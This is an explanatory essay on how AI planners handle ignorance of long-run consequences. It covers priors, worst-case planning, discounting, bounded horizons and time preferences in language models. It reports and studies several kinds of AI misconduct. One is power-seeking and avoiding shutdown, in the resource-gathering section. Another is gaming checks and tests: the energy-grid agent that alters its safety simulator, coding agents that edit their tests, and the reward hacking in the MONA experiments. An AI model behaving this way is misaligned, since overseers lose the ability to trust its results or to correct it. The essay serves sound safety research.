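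With the second, the dogmatic prior, the agent can end up following any rule of behavior that a computer could carry out. The agent starts with a high credence that the world will behave normally as long as it obeys the rule, but will give it zero reward forever once it disobeys. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and this credence is about 0.99. Disobeying is then worth at most about 0.01, and the agent will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying. It never discovers its mistake, because while it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no punishment. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a point for each digit it guesses correctly in a sequence of zeros and ones. It may stick to a rule that is right a third of the time, even though random guessing would be right half the time.

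*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a third prior, which prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from taking any action.

These priors are contrived. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural, and the indifference prior stops working if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. But they know of no satisfactory test for telling natural machines from unnatural ones. They also point out that dogmatic priors can mislead Bayesian reinforcement-learning agents in general, except those that look far enough ahead in environments where every situation can always be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent.

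Exploration is the usual remedy. An agent that sometimes disobeys will find out that no punishment follows, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding exploration to AIXI. But Leike and Hutter note that one exploring agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

An agent can't explore effects on the remote future, because it can't go back and try the other act. Even AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the value of what it does, not of the acts it passes up. This matters even if the speed-limit planner's prior isn't bizarre. If two reasonable priors disagree about effects that no observation will ever test, they will go on disagreeing, and a planner's choice may depend on which one its designers used.

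### Guarding against the worst case

Designers could instead give the planner a set of probability functions and have it judge each act by its lowest expected value under any of them. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies how such an agent can learn. In an ordinary bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several levers whose rewards follow fixed but unknown probability distributions. In Kosoy's version, each lever has a set of possible distributions, and an adversary picks one from the set in every round. For certain families of problems, Kosoy proves limits on how far the agent's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known the sets.

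Such an agent can make decisions without anyone inventing a precise probability. But Kosoy's guarantees are for an agent that plays many rounds and sees the result of each, and nobody ever sees the total consequences of even one act.

Worst-case planners can also give up good projects. Take a project that is worth 2 if it runs for 1,000 steps without a breakdown and 0 if it doesn't, when abandoning it now is worth 1. The planner's model includes no risk of breakdown, but the planner allows for a risk of up to 0.001 per step. In the worst case, the project has only a 37% chance of finishing and is worth 0.74, so the planner abandons it. If the model was right, the planner gets 1 when it could have had 2. The risk it allows for accumulates with each step, so it would have accepted the same project at 600 steps, where the worst case is worth about 1.1.

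Which choice counts as cautious depends on whether the designers treat doing nothing as safe. In the donation example, the worst-case rule favored keeping the money only because the example set the value of keeping it at 0. But a future in which the donor keeps the money could also go badly. Suppose the planner compares total outcomes, and the remote future could be as bad as −1,000 whichever act it chooses. Donating adds a direct benefit of 10, so its worst case is −990, compared with −1,000 for keeping the money, and the same rule now favors donating.

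### Why a clueless planner may still gather resources

A planner that knows little about the distant future may still have a clear preference about what to do next. Suppose the donor can wait a year, at no cost, and will then learn whether the donation's later effect would be +50 or −50. After good news, donating is worth 60. After bad news, the donor keeps the money. The expected value of waiting is therefore 60p, compared with 100p − 40 for donating at once, so waiting is better by

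60p − (100p − 40) = 40(1 − p).

If p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, this advantage ranges from 12 to 28. The donor could not rank giving now against never giving, which is worth 0, but waiting is better than both under every credence in the set.

The same reasoning gives a planner a motive to acquire money, computing power and information, and to avoid being switched off. Suppose a planner must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, as being switched off does, and the other leads to a hall from which the planner can reach any of three. The value of each outcome is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the rest, and the planner will learn the values before it has to leave the hall. The single outcome is worth ½ on average, while the best of the three is worth ¾ on average.

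The standard formal source for this argument is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. In the two-door example, the best of the four outcomes lies beyond the hall for three quarters of reward functions. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to agents that don't choose optimally. Roughly, the result holds if changing an agent's goal could redirect it to any of the available outcomes.

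The theorem and the donor's case involve different kinds of ignorance. In the 2021 theorem, the agent knows its environment and its reward function, but an outside observer doesn't know which reward function the agent has. A clueless planner is itself ignorant, so it gains from keeping options open only if it expects to learn something before it chooses. If the donor will never find out whether the later effect is good or bad, waiting is no better than deciding now. Likewise, keeping three outcomes available is no better than keeping one if the planner in the hall will never learn what they are worth.

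Critics can also question whether claims about "most reward functions" apply to real systems, since designers don't pick reward functions at random. J. Dmitri Gallow found in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that even agents with randomly chosen desires are biased only toward certain kinds of acts, including those that leave them more choices later. But Gallow thinks these biases at best weakly support the prediction that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe.

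Greaves's argument suggests a different objection, that gathering resources has remote effects too. Suppose that holding on to the money for a year will eventually do either 100 units of good or 100 of harm, and that the credence in good could again be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The expected value of this effect then ranges from −40 to +40, which is wide enough to outweigh the advantage of 12 to 28. An agent with imprecise credences would therefore be as clueless about waiting as about donating.

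A planner with precise credences would not notice the problem. If its model treats resources as useful and contains no specific account of how gathering them does harm, the planner will gather them. Designers should therefore not expect a planner to be passive just because it can't foresee the distant future.

### When the designers are the ignorant ones

In a March 2026 paper, Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that, unlike a clueless planner, knows how its environment works. It chooses the policy that scores highest on a reward function that depends only on outcomes. The designers' preferences are too complicated to write down, so this reward function is a proxy for them. They ask how much information about those preferences the proxy must contain for the agent to be safe.

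They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best an agent can do with a policy chosen in complete ignorance. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result when a highly capable agent maximizes a goal unrelated to the designers' preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world to match some random pattern in its camera images. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two baselines.

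Their main theorem says that an agent stays above the threshold only if the proxy contains at least

D / a

bits of information about the designers' preferences. Here a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D measures how far the threshold is above the result of pursuing an unrelated goal. The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is statistically independent of the value of every other, and of which outcomes the agent can attain.

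Dividing by *a* makes the requirement large because the designers need to describe a long list of good outcomes. If they described only one, the agent probably couldn't attain it. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for a coding agent, one outcome might take terabytes to specify and the list might need millions or billions of entries. They imagine such an agent maintaining an energy grid's software and being rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designers could forbid this trick, but they couldn't forbid every similar one.

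The proxy may need far less information than terabytes. If the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline for an unrelated goal is 0.001, on a scale where 1 is the best possible result, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a large company could conceivably supply. According to the paper, D depends on how much information it takes to pick out some safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, that is about 20 bits, so the requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

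The independence assumption also matters a great deal, because it means that learning one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. In an extension, Marklund and colleagues group similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays as large if all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. That condition is hard to believe for broad groups. "The lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" covers an enormous number of outcomes, and a capable agent could probably achieve at least one of them in almost any environment.

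They also prove that a moderate amount of optimization can help. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing that much and a limit on the agent's capabilities that together let the agent do better than the best ignorant policy, as long as some ignorant policies might turn out better than others. Engineers already impose such limits when they keep a trained system close to its original behavior or stop its training early.

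On this account, catastrophe comes from competence, so a planner's ignorance would protect people only from harms that require the knowledge it lacks. A planner that is clueless about the remote future can still be competent in the short term. For example, an agent that manages the power grid could cause a blackout next week without being able to foresee the next century.

### How far language-model agents fit the picture

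Today's AI agents built on language models only partly resemble the four-part planner. As Marklund and colleagues note, developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, stop early, and then deploy them with fixed parameters. In use, these systems don't explicitly maximize anything, though some researchers worry that they may behave as if they did. Researchers don't yet know when that would be dangerous. Unlike the speed-limit planner, a language model can also answer that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

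Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work, which is some evidence that agents pursue a score. This fits the view of agents as maximizers within a single task, but it doesn't suggest concern for long-run consequences. An agent that cared what happened to the program's later users would have had a reason to leave the tests alone.

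The best-known measure of progress in AI agents, the "time horizon" published by the research organization METR, has a name that is easy to misread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. METR explains that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour math problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because someone could split them among many workers.

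METR has found exponential growth in time horizons since 2019, but in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities AI systems need for AI research and development were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take people 30 minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

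No one can simply extend the trend to tasks that take years, either. In a note on its measure's limitations, METR (2026) calls speculation about time horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

These tests end when the agent completes the task or fails, and nothing that happens later affects the score. The horizon in the planner's formula is how far ahead the agent counts consequences, which can differ enormously from the length of the task. An agent might take five minutes to draft a speed-limit order that changes who is born for centuries, or do a day's worth of expert work on a program that nobody ever runs.

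## Whether discounting the future answers the problem

Designers of planners usually set the discount factor γ a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. This keeps the remote future from dominating every choice and can make a clueless agent decisive. Whether the agent has a good reason for its decision depends on why the designers discounted.

### How fast the weights shrink

With γ at 0.99, a reward t steps away has a weight of 0.99^t. The weights of all the steps add up to

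1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

Engineers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, because the total weight is the same as if the agent counted 100 steps in full and ignored the rest. About 37% of the weight still falls after the first 100 steps, so the horizon isn't a cut-off. But a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of only about 0.00004, so it would take about 23,000 such rewards to match one reward now.

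If no reward can exceed r_max, everything from step T onward is worth at most

γ^T·r_max + γ^(T+1)·r_max + … = γ^T·r_max/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a maximum reward r_max of 1 per step and a horizon T of 1,000 steps, rewards after the horizon can add at most γ^T r_max/(1 − γ), or about 0.0043, to an act's discounted total. If rewards also can't be negative, an act that is ahead by 0.01 after 1,000 steps will stay ahead, and the agent can know this without forecasting anything beyond that point.

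The guarantee holds only if rewards never exceed a fixed bound, r_max. If the rewards at stake grow by 2% a step, they grow faster than a γ of 0.99 shrinks them, and the discounted total grows without limit. The length of a step also matters. A hundred steps last less than two hours if each is a minute, and a century if each is a year.

### Smaller stakes with the same sign

In the donation example, a possible later effect of +50 or −50 left the expected value of donating anywhere from −10 to +30. If that effect comes t steps after the gift, the expected value runs from

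10 − 20γ^t to 10 + 20γ^t.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, donating is better on every credence once the effect is at least 69 steps away. The donor can now choose, but knows no more than before about whether the effect will be good or bad. Discounting shrinks the value of both possibilities by the same factor and doesn't change the credences.

The verdict can also depend on γ. For an effect 200 steps away, the expected value runs from about 7 to 13 if γ is 0.99, so the donor should give. If γ is 0.999, it runs from about −6 to 26, and the donor is clueless again. Larger stakes can also make the donor clueless. If the later effect is worth plus or minus 50 million, it can shift the expected value by more than 800 in either direction, even at 1,000 steps and a γ of 0.99.

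Discounting does little to resolve conflicts in the near future. If the effect of ±50 is only ten steps away, the expected value still ranges from about −8 to 28. Discounting also doesn't make incommensurable goods comparable. When a higher speed limit saves hours and causes deaths in the same year, γ reduces the weight of both equally, and the designers still need a rate of exchange between hours and lives.

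A further problem is that γ depends only on when an effect occurs, not on how well the agent can foresee it. Even if geologists were sure that a nuclear waste store would leak in 5,000 years, with γ at 0.99 a year the deaths of eight billion people then would count for about a trillionth of one death today. The agent would ignore a catastrophe it could foresee but give nearly full weight to next year's effects, which it might not understand.

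### When the undiscounted total has no value

Some economists discount the future because undiscounted totals may not make mathematical sense. If one policy yields a reward of 1 at every step forever and another yields 2, both undiscounted totals are infinite, so comparing them doesn't show that the second policy is better.

In *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019), Partha Dasgupta gives an example from the mathematician David Gale. Infinitely many generations have to share one cake that never spoils or grows. Each extra slice adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, so moving some cake from a generation with more to one with less improves any unequal division. The only equal division gives everybody nothing, which is the worst division, so there is no best way to share the cake.

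Economists and engineers have two main ways to compare endless futures without discounting. The overtaking criterion, which Koopmans and von Weizsäcker introduced in 1965, ranks one future above another if, from some date on, its running total is always at least as high. This correctly ranks 2 forever above 1 forever, but it gives no best division of the cake, because every division has a better one. The average-reward criterion instead divides each running total by the number of steps and compares the values these averages approach. It ignores anything that happens in a finite period, so a million years of misery followed by endless happiness scores as well as endless happiness from the start.

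Neither overtaking nor average reward gives much guidance to someone who judges acts by their actual results. If the later effects of +1 or −1 continue forever in the case of the old lady crossing the road, the difference between the totals for helping and walking past is a random walk. It keeps crossing zero forever, so neither act ever overtakes the other for good. Their average rewards are also equal. Judged by expected value, however, helping is ahead by 1 at every date, so it overtakes walking past at once.

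A theorem also supports discounting. Following Koopmans, Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no numerical measure of endless streams of well-being can treat all generations equally while also giving nearly identical streams nearly identical values and rising whenever some generation gains and none loses. This argument would hold even if people could foresee everything. But it applies only if the future is endless, and it doesn't determine how much to discount. An agent can also avoid the conclusion by ranking streams without assigning each a number, as the overtaking criterion does.

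### Impatience and kinship

People who discount the future usually have other reasons. We can test each reason by asking whether it would still hold if we could foresee the far future. If it would not, it is a response to ignorance, and the agent should account for it in its probabilities rather than in its measure of value.

Pure time preference, which gives well-being less weight merely because it comes later, passes this test because it doesn't depend on ignorance. But many philosophers think it is wrong. Sidgwick wrote that the time at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. Frank Ramsey, in his 1928 paper on saving, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on "the weakness of the imagination". At a discount rate of 5% a year, one death today outweighs 39 billion deaths in 500 years. Derek Parfit,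 partly in joint work with Tyler Cowen, argued that people who discount are usually thinking of something that tends to change with time, such as probability or wealth, and should count that thing directly.

Ramsey had been more relaxed about discounting in private. In an earlier after-dinner talk, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, he said that he applied perspective to time as well as space. He believed that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but said that the "present value at compound interest" of this was almost nothing.

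The best defense of pure time preference appeals to family ties. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen points out that people may care more about their spouses than about strangers without thinking that strangers have a lower moral status. They may likewise care more about their children than about their grandchildren, and more about their grandchildren than about later descendants. Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when it comes to inflicting grave harm. Mogensen answers that most people would find it much harder to justify turning a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger, which seems right.

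Parfit's other objection is that nobody should care less about their own descendants than about strangers alive today, so the discounting has to level off. Mogensen accepts this. A constant rate of 1.5% a year for 500 years would be justified only if we valued one of ourselves above 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive. People in rich countries also have no reason based on family ties to prefer poor people living now to poor people living later, if they are related to neither.

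Mogensen thinks these limits largely disappear when humanity acts as a whole, as it does on climate change. For example, two mothers might be able to save two of three drowning people, but only by working together. One is the first mother's son, another is the second mother's daughter, and the third is a stranger to both. Together the mothers have most reason to save their two children, although neither has a personal reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Everyone alive today might similarly have a shared reason to favor the next generation, who are their children.

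Partiality toward people now alive could justify some discounting by a government, or by an AI planner that acts on their behalf. It doesn't solve cluelessness, because the weight of later people never falls below that of a stranger. Even if the people a donation helps now count a thousand times as much as strangers, its direct benefit rises only from 10 to 10,000, and a remote effect of plus or minus 50 million can still outweigh that.

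### Extinction and growing wealth

Sidgwick made an exception for the uncertainty of the future. The clearest case is the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy a benefit. In his work on climate change, the economist Nicholas Stern discounted well-being by 0.1% a year for the risk of human extinction and rejected discounting it any further. William Nordhaus used a rate of 1.5%. Well-being 200 years from now counts about 82% as much as well-being today at Stern's rate, and about 5% as much at Nordhaus's.

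Extinction risk is a reason to discount the future only while the date of extinction is unknown. Someone who knew the date would give full weight to everything before it and none to anything after. Without that knowledge, the risk belongs in the expected-value calculation, and an agent whose model already includes extinction would count it twice if it also lowered the discount factor γ. A fixed γ is also wrong for any act that changes the risk, because the discount rate then differs between that act and its alternative, and the agent may not know which has the lower rate. Tarsney's rate of disruption raises the same difficulty.

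Growing wealth is a reason to discount money, but not well-being. An extra dollar usually means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so if later generations are richer, a dollar does less good for them. Economists combine this with pure time preference in the Ramsey formula,

r = δ + ηg,

where r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years, and a dollar for them then will do half as much good as a dollar does now. This would still be true if we could foresee the future, provided we foresaw growth. If we foresaw a collapse, the same formula could give a negative rate and make later dollars count for more. A planner whose rewards already measure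 well-being shouldn't make this adjustment at all.

Some economists argue that a rate near zero asks too much of people alive today. Dasgupta considers a simple economy in which savings earn 5% a year, and the best share of output to save is

s = (0.05 − δ)/(0.05η).

With Stern's values, δ at 0.1% and η at 1, people should save 98% of what they produce, which Dasgupta calls outlandish. Nordhaus's earlier values, 3% and 1, give 40%. But the formula also gives a lower share without any impatience. It falls to a third if δ is zero and η is 3, which expresses a stronger dislike of inequality between generations. Discounting can also be harmful in an economy that depends on exhaustible resources, where a positive δ can lead to a plan under which consumption eventually falls to zero, while a δ of zero lets it grow indefinitely.

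### When the rate itself is uncertain

Anyone who discounts over centuries also has to guess what the right rate will be. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) considers uncertainty about the return on capital, which depends on technologies nobody can yet imagine. He argues that an agent should average the discount factors that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves.

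The difference is enormous over long periods. Say the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% forever. The average rate is 3%, but the average weight after t years is

½·e^(−0.01t) + ½·e^(−0.05t).

| Years from now | Weight at a certain 3% | Weight if 1% and 5% are equally likely | Constant rate that gives the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.19 | 1.7% |
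| 500 | 0.0000003 | 0.0034 | 1.1% |

If the right discount rate could be either 1% or 5%, nearly all the weight in the average after 500 years comes from the 1% possibility, because a 5% rate shrinks value to about a hundred-billionth over that time. Weitzman proves that the effective rate always approaches the lowest possible rate over time, however unlikely that rate is.

Economists have argued over whether Weitzman averaged the right quantity. If the agent instead averages the future value of a dollar invested today, the high rates dominate the average, and the effective rate rises towards the highest possible one. Freeman (2010) supports Weitzman, proving that this alternative can lead a planner to reject projects that increase expected utility.

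Weitzman's result makes discounting a much weaker defense against cluelessness. His proof allows the lowest rate to be zero. If an agent extends his method to moral uncertainty and has a 1% credence that Sidgwick was right about well-being, its weight on future well-being never falls below 0.01. The remote effect worth plus or minus 50 million could then shift the expected value of the donation by 200,000 either way, no matter how far off it was. The agent averages only because it doesn't know the correct rate, so its ignorance here is a reason to care more about the remote future.

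### Protection against a poor model

The strongest argument for discounting is that it can help an agent plan when its model is poor, whether or not later rewards matter less. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the discount factor γ used to evaluate an agent from the γ the agent uses to plan. They show that an agent with a poor model can perform better, as measured by the evaluation γ, if it plans with a lower γ.

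In their main experiment, they generated 1,000 random problems, each with ten states and two possible actions. Every action led to one of five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities. The agent's task was to maximize reward with γ at 0.99, but it had to learn how the environment worked from 5, 10, 20 or 50 short records of random behavior. It then computed the best policy for its learned model at values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and they measured how well each policy did in the real environment.

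The best discount factor (γ) for planning averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, far below the true value of 0.99. It rose as the agent got more data, both on average and in almost every individual problem.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. With γ at 0, the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so errors about what happens next can't mislead it. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on what the model predicts. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number can grow from one to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, which gives the agent many more chances to pick one that looks good only because of errors in the model.

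They also prove an upper limit on the agent's loss, which has two parts. The first comes from being short-sighted and falls to zero as the planning γ approaches the true one. The second comes from trusting a bad model. It grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − γ)² and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the second part by at least 100, and the agent would need at least 10,000 times as much data to offset this. The limit is loose, though. Its first part alone allows a loss of 90 out of a possible 100 points when planning with 0.9, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that a low γ helps in practice.

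*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later replicated the basic finding, and *POMRL* (2022) found that the best horizon also gets longer when the agent starts with better knowledge of its environment.

A planner that fails at long range doesn't always need a shorter horizon. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), a planner reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. When its objective was replaced with a learned estimate of how long a goal would take to reach, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances, so its model had already been good enough. With a less accurate model, the planner succeeded only 34% of the time using the learned objective, compared with 70% using a simpler objective.

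Discounting can also stop an agent from learning. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares agents that plan only for reward with agents that also value reducing their uncertainty. On two tasks that required several observations, the second kind did better by 7 and 22 percentage points when the discount factor γ was 0.99. When γ was 0.9, the two behaved identically, because the benefit of an observation came too late to affect their choices. This is a serious drawback for a clueless agent, whose best option may be to wait and find out more.

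Perfect foresight would remove this reason for discounting, since an agent with a perfect model should plan with the true γ. Planning with a low γ is therefore a decision procedure, like buying an index fund, and doesn't change which policy is best. It is a good procedure when the agent's long-range estimates are mostly noise. That describes simple cluelessness quite well, and a low γ would keep a planner from acting on tiny, meaningless differences between its estimates of two remote futures.

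The random problems were also unusually easy for short-sighted agents. Each action could move the agent to any of half the states, so the effect of each choice probably faded within a few steps, as the effect of the first toss does in Shiller's game with two coins. An agent could lose far more by ignoring the distant effects of a permanent mistake.

We also cannot tune γ for the remote future as engineers can for these problems. Jiang and colleagues chose a good γ by cross-validation, learning a model from part of the data and testing the resulting policy on the rest. Doing this for effects 1,000 years away would require records of how such effects had turned out.

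### How language models discount

Researchers can infer something like a discount factor γ from a language model's choices between, say, money now and money later, even though the model has no γ for those choices. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they worked out what later amount a model treated as equal to $1,000 now.

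GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward after a delay of t has the weight

1/(1 + kt),

where k measures impatience. An exponential curve, which is what a constant γ produces, fitted poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size and the exponential fit got worse, though the researchers left out models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. People also tend to discount hyperbolically.

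The shape of the discount curve matters because a hyperbolic curve flattens out. With k at 0.01, a reward 1,000 steps away still has a weight of 0.09, about 2,000 times its weight under exponential discounting with γ at 0.99. The hyperbolic weights of all future steps also add up to infinity, so there is no limit on how much the remote future can matter. A model's answers about money over five years are poor evidence of how it would treat effects over centuries, but they give no reason to expect it to discount those effects to almost nothing.

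Estimates of language models' patience vary widely. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a smaller model less patient and a larger one more patient.

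Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could take a deadline into account. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. The money would be useful only if it arrived before a deadline of one to five years. The small model at the center of the study chose the larger sum, which would arrive too late, about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

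Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found that reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt told them to be future-oriented. One sentence in a prompt may therefore change how much weight a model gives to later consequences, without giving it any information about what they will be.

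## Whether a bounded horizon answers the problem

A bound removes some effects from the calculation, whereas discounting gives distant effects less weight. Designers could set the horizon T to 30 years, so that the agent ignores everything later. They could give the agent a defined task, such as drafting a speed-limit order, and score it only on how well it does that. Or they could have it ignore exactly the effects it is clueless about, whenever they occur.

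Any of these bounds can let a clueless agent reach a decision. To see whether the agent has a good reason for that decision, we can ask whether anything besides ignorance justifies the bound, whether the verdict would stay the same if the bound were moved, and whether anyone is accountable for the consequences beyond it.

### Stopping at a date

Suppose a project yields +5 in its first ten years, −8 in the next ten and +10 in the ten after that. An agent that compares it with doing nothing, which is worth 0, gets a different answer depending on where it stops counting:

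| Counting stops after | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | +5 | Go ahead |
| 20 years | −3 | Don't |
| 30 years | +7 | Go ahead |

If the value arrives evenly within each decade, the running total falls below zero early in the 17th year and returns to zero at the end of the 23rd. An agent whose cut-off lies between those dates rejects the project, and an agent with any other cut-off up to 30 years accepts it. Two design teams that agree about every consequence could therefore build agents that make opposite choices. The +7 isn't final either, because consequences after the 30th year could make the total negative again.

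A cut-off can also make cluelessness depend on small differences in timing. If the uncertain later effect in the donation example comes in year 31, an agent with a 30-year horizon counts only the direct benefit of 10 and gives. If it comes in year 29, the value of giving again ranges from −10 to +30, and the agent cannot determine whether to give.

Some cutoff dates would be justified even if we could foresee everything. For example, the organizers of a three-month exhibition can plan its lighting for only three months because they will then take the lights down. Shiller's argument about chance suggests, more generally, that an agent loses almost nothing by ignoring later events if its act soon stops influencing their probabilities. But this doesn't hold for permanent changes, and nobody has a comparable reason for ignoring everything that happens more than 30 years after a speed limit takes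 effect.

### Behavior near the cut-off

An agent with a fixed end date has no reason to leave anything behind. Suppose a planner is scored on how much timber it cuts within 30 years from a forest that starts with 100 units and grows by 5% a year. The best plan is to wait until the last year and then cut down every tree, which yields about 432 units and leaves bare ground.

Designers can avoid a fixed end date by having a timber planner always count consequences over the next 30 years. But each year its best plan is still to wait another 30 years before cutting, so it never cuts any timber. The moving horizon also excludes any harm more than 30 years away, and by the time the planner counts that harm, it may be too late to prevent.

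Chess programs have a related problem, which the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the horizon effect in 1973. A program can search only a limited number of moves ahead. Suppose it searches six, counting each side's moves separately, and finds that it will lose its queen on the fourth. A queen is worth about nine pawns. If the program first offers two pawns that its opponent has to capture, it delays the queen's loss until the eighth move, beyond the search. The search then shows a loss of two pawns instead of nine, so the program gives up the first pawn. After the capture, the queen is again four moves from being lost, and the same calculation favors giving up another pawn. The program may continue until it has no pawns left to offer, and then lose the queen anyway.

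A cut-off can make an agent overlook harms that come after it. It can also give the agent a reason to delay harms until after the cut-off, even if the delay makes them worse. For example, a road-maintenance planner with a 30-year cut-off could put off repairs so that the bridges fail in year 31.

Chess programs reduce the problem by searching further when a position is unstable, such as in the middle of a series of captures, and stopping only when it is quiet. A planner could likewise extend its horizon until the consequences of its act settle down. But it would need a way to recognize when this had happened, and the consequences of an act that changes who is born may never settle down.

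### What a value estimate brings back

A planner that stops at a bounded horizon can add an estimate, W, of the value of the state it ends in, just as a chess program estimates how good the final position is when it stops searching. The forest planner will leave some trees standing if they add enough to W. In the three-period example, an agent that stops after 20 years and adds W gets a total of −3 + W, so it accepts the project whenever W is above 3. With the correct estimate of 10, the total is the full +7.

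The estimate solves these problems only by bringing the later years back into the calculation, along with any ignorance about them. If W could reasonably be anywhere from −5 to +15, the total runs from −8 to +12, and the agent is clueless again. Setting W to 0 would let the agent decide, but would also give it a reason to cut down the forest.

In the extreme case, an agent looks only one step ahead and chooses the act with the greatest

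r + E[W(next state)].

If W is the true value of acting as well as possible from then on, this agent makes the same choices as one that plans the entire future. Its choices still take the future beyond its short horizon into account, because whoever supplies W has already done the long-range thinking.

### Limiting an agent to its task

A defined task limits which effects an agent considers, by subject as well as by time. An agent that drafts speed-limit orders might be responsible for making the wording clear and consistent with the law, while officials decide whether to sign. This fits Finnis's view that people can calculate once they have a definite objective. The agent doesn't need to weigh travel time against lives, or consider whether the official should have trained as a nurse. But the order it drafts will still affect who is born for centuries to come, so someone else has to decide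 whether those effects matter.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that divides the work in roughly this way. They designed it to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers would not want. They are concerned with tricks that take several steps, where an early step earns little by itself but sets up a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward reinforces the early step, so the agent can learn the whole trick. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each step only on

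immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be later. The agent then gains nothing by setting up a trick unless the overseer approves of the setup.

The researchers tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting lists, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but did better on high-quality tests the researchers had held back.

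In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. In the invented data, the applicant's finances indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality indicated it every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that relied on finances alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training beat this by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Switching the nationalities sharply lowered its score. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the switch made no difference.

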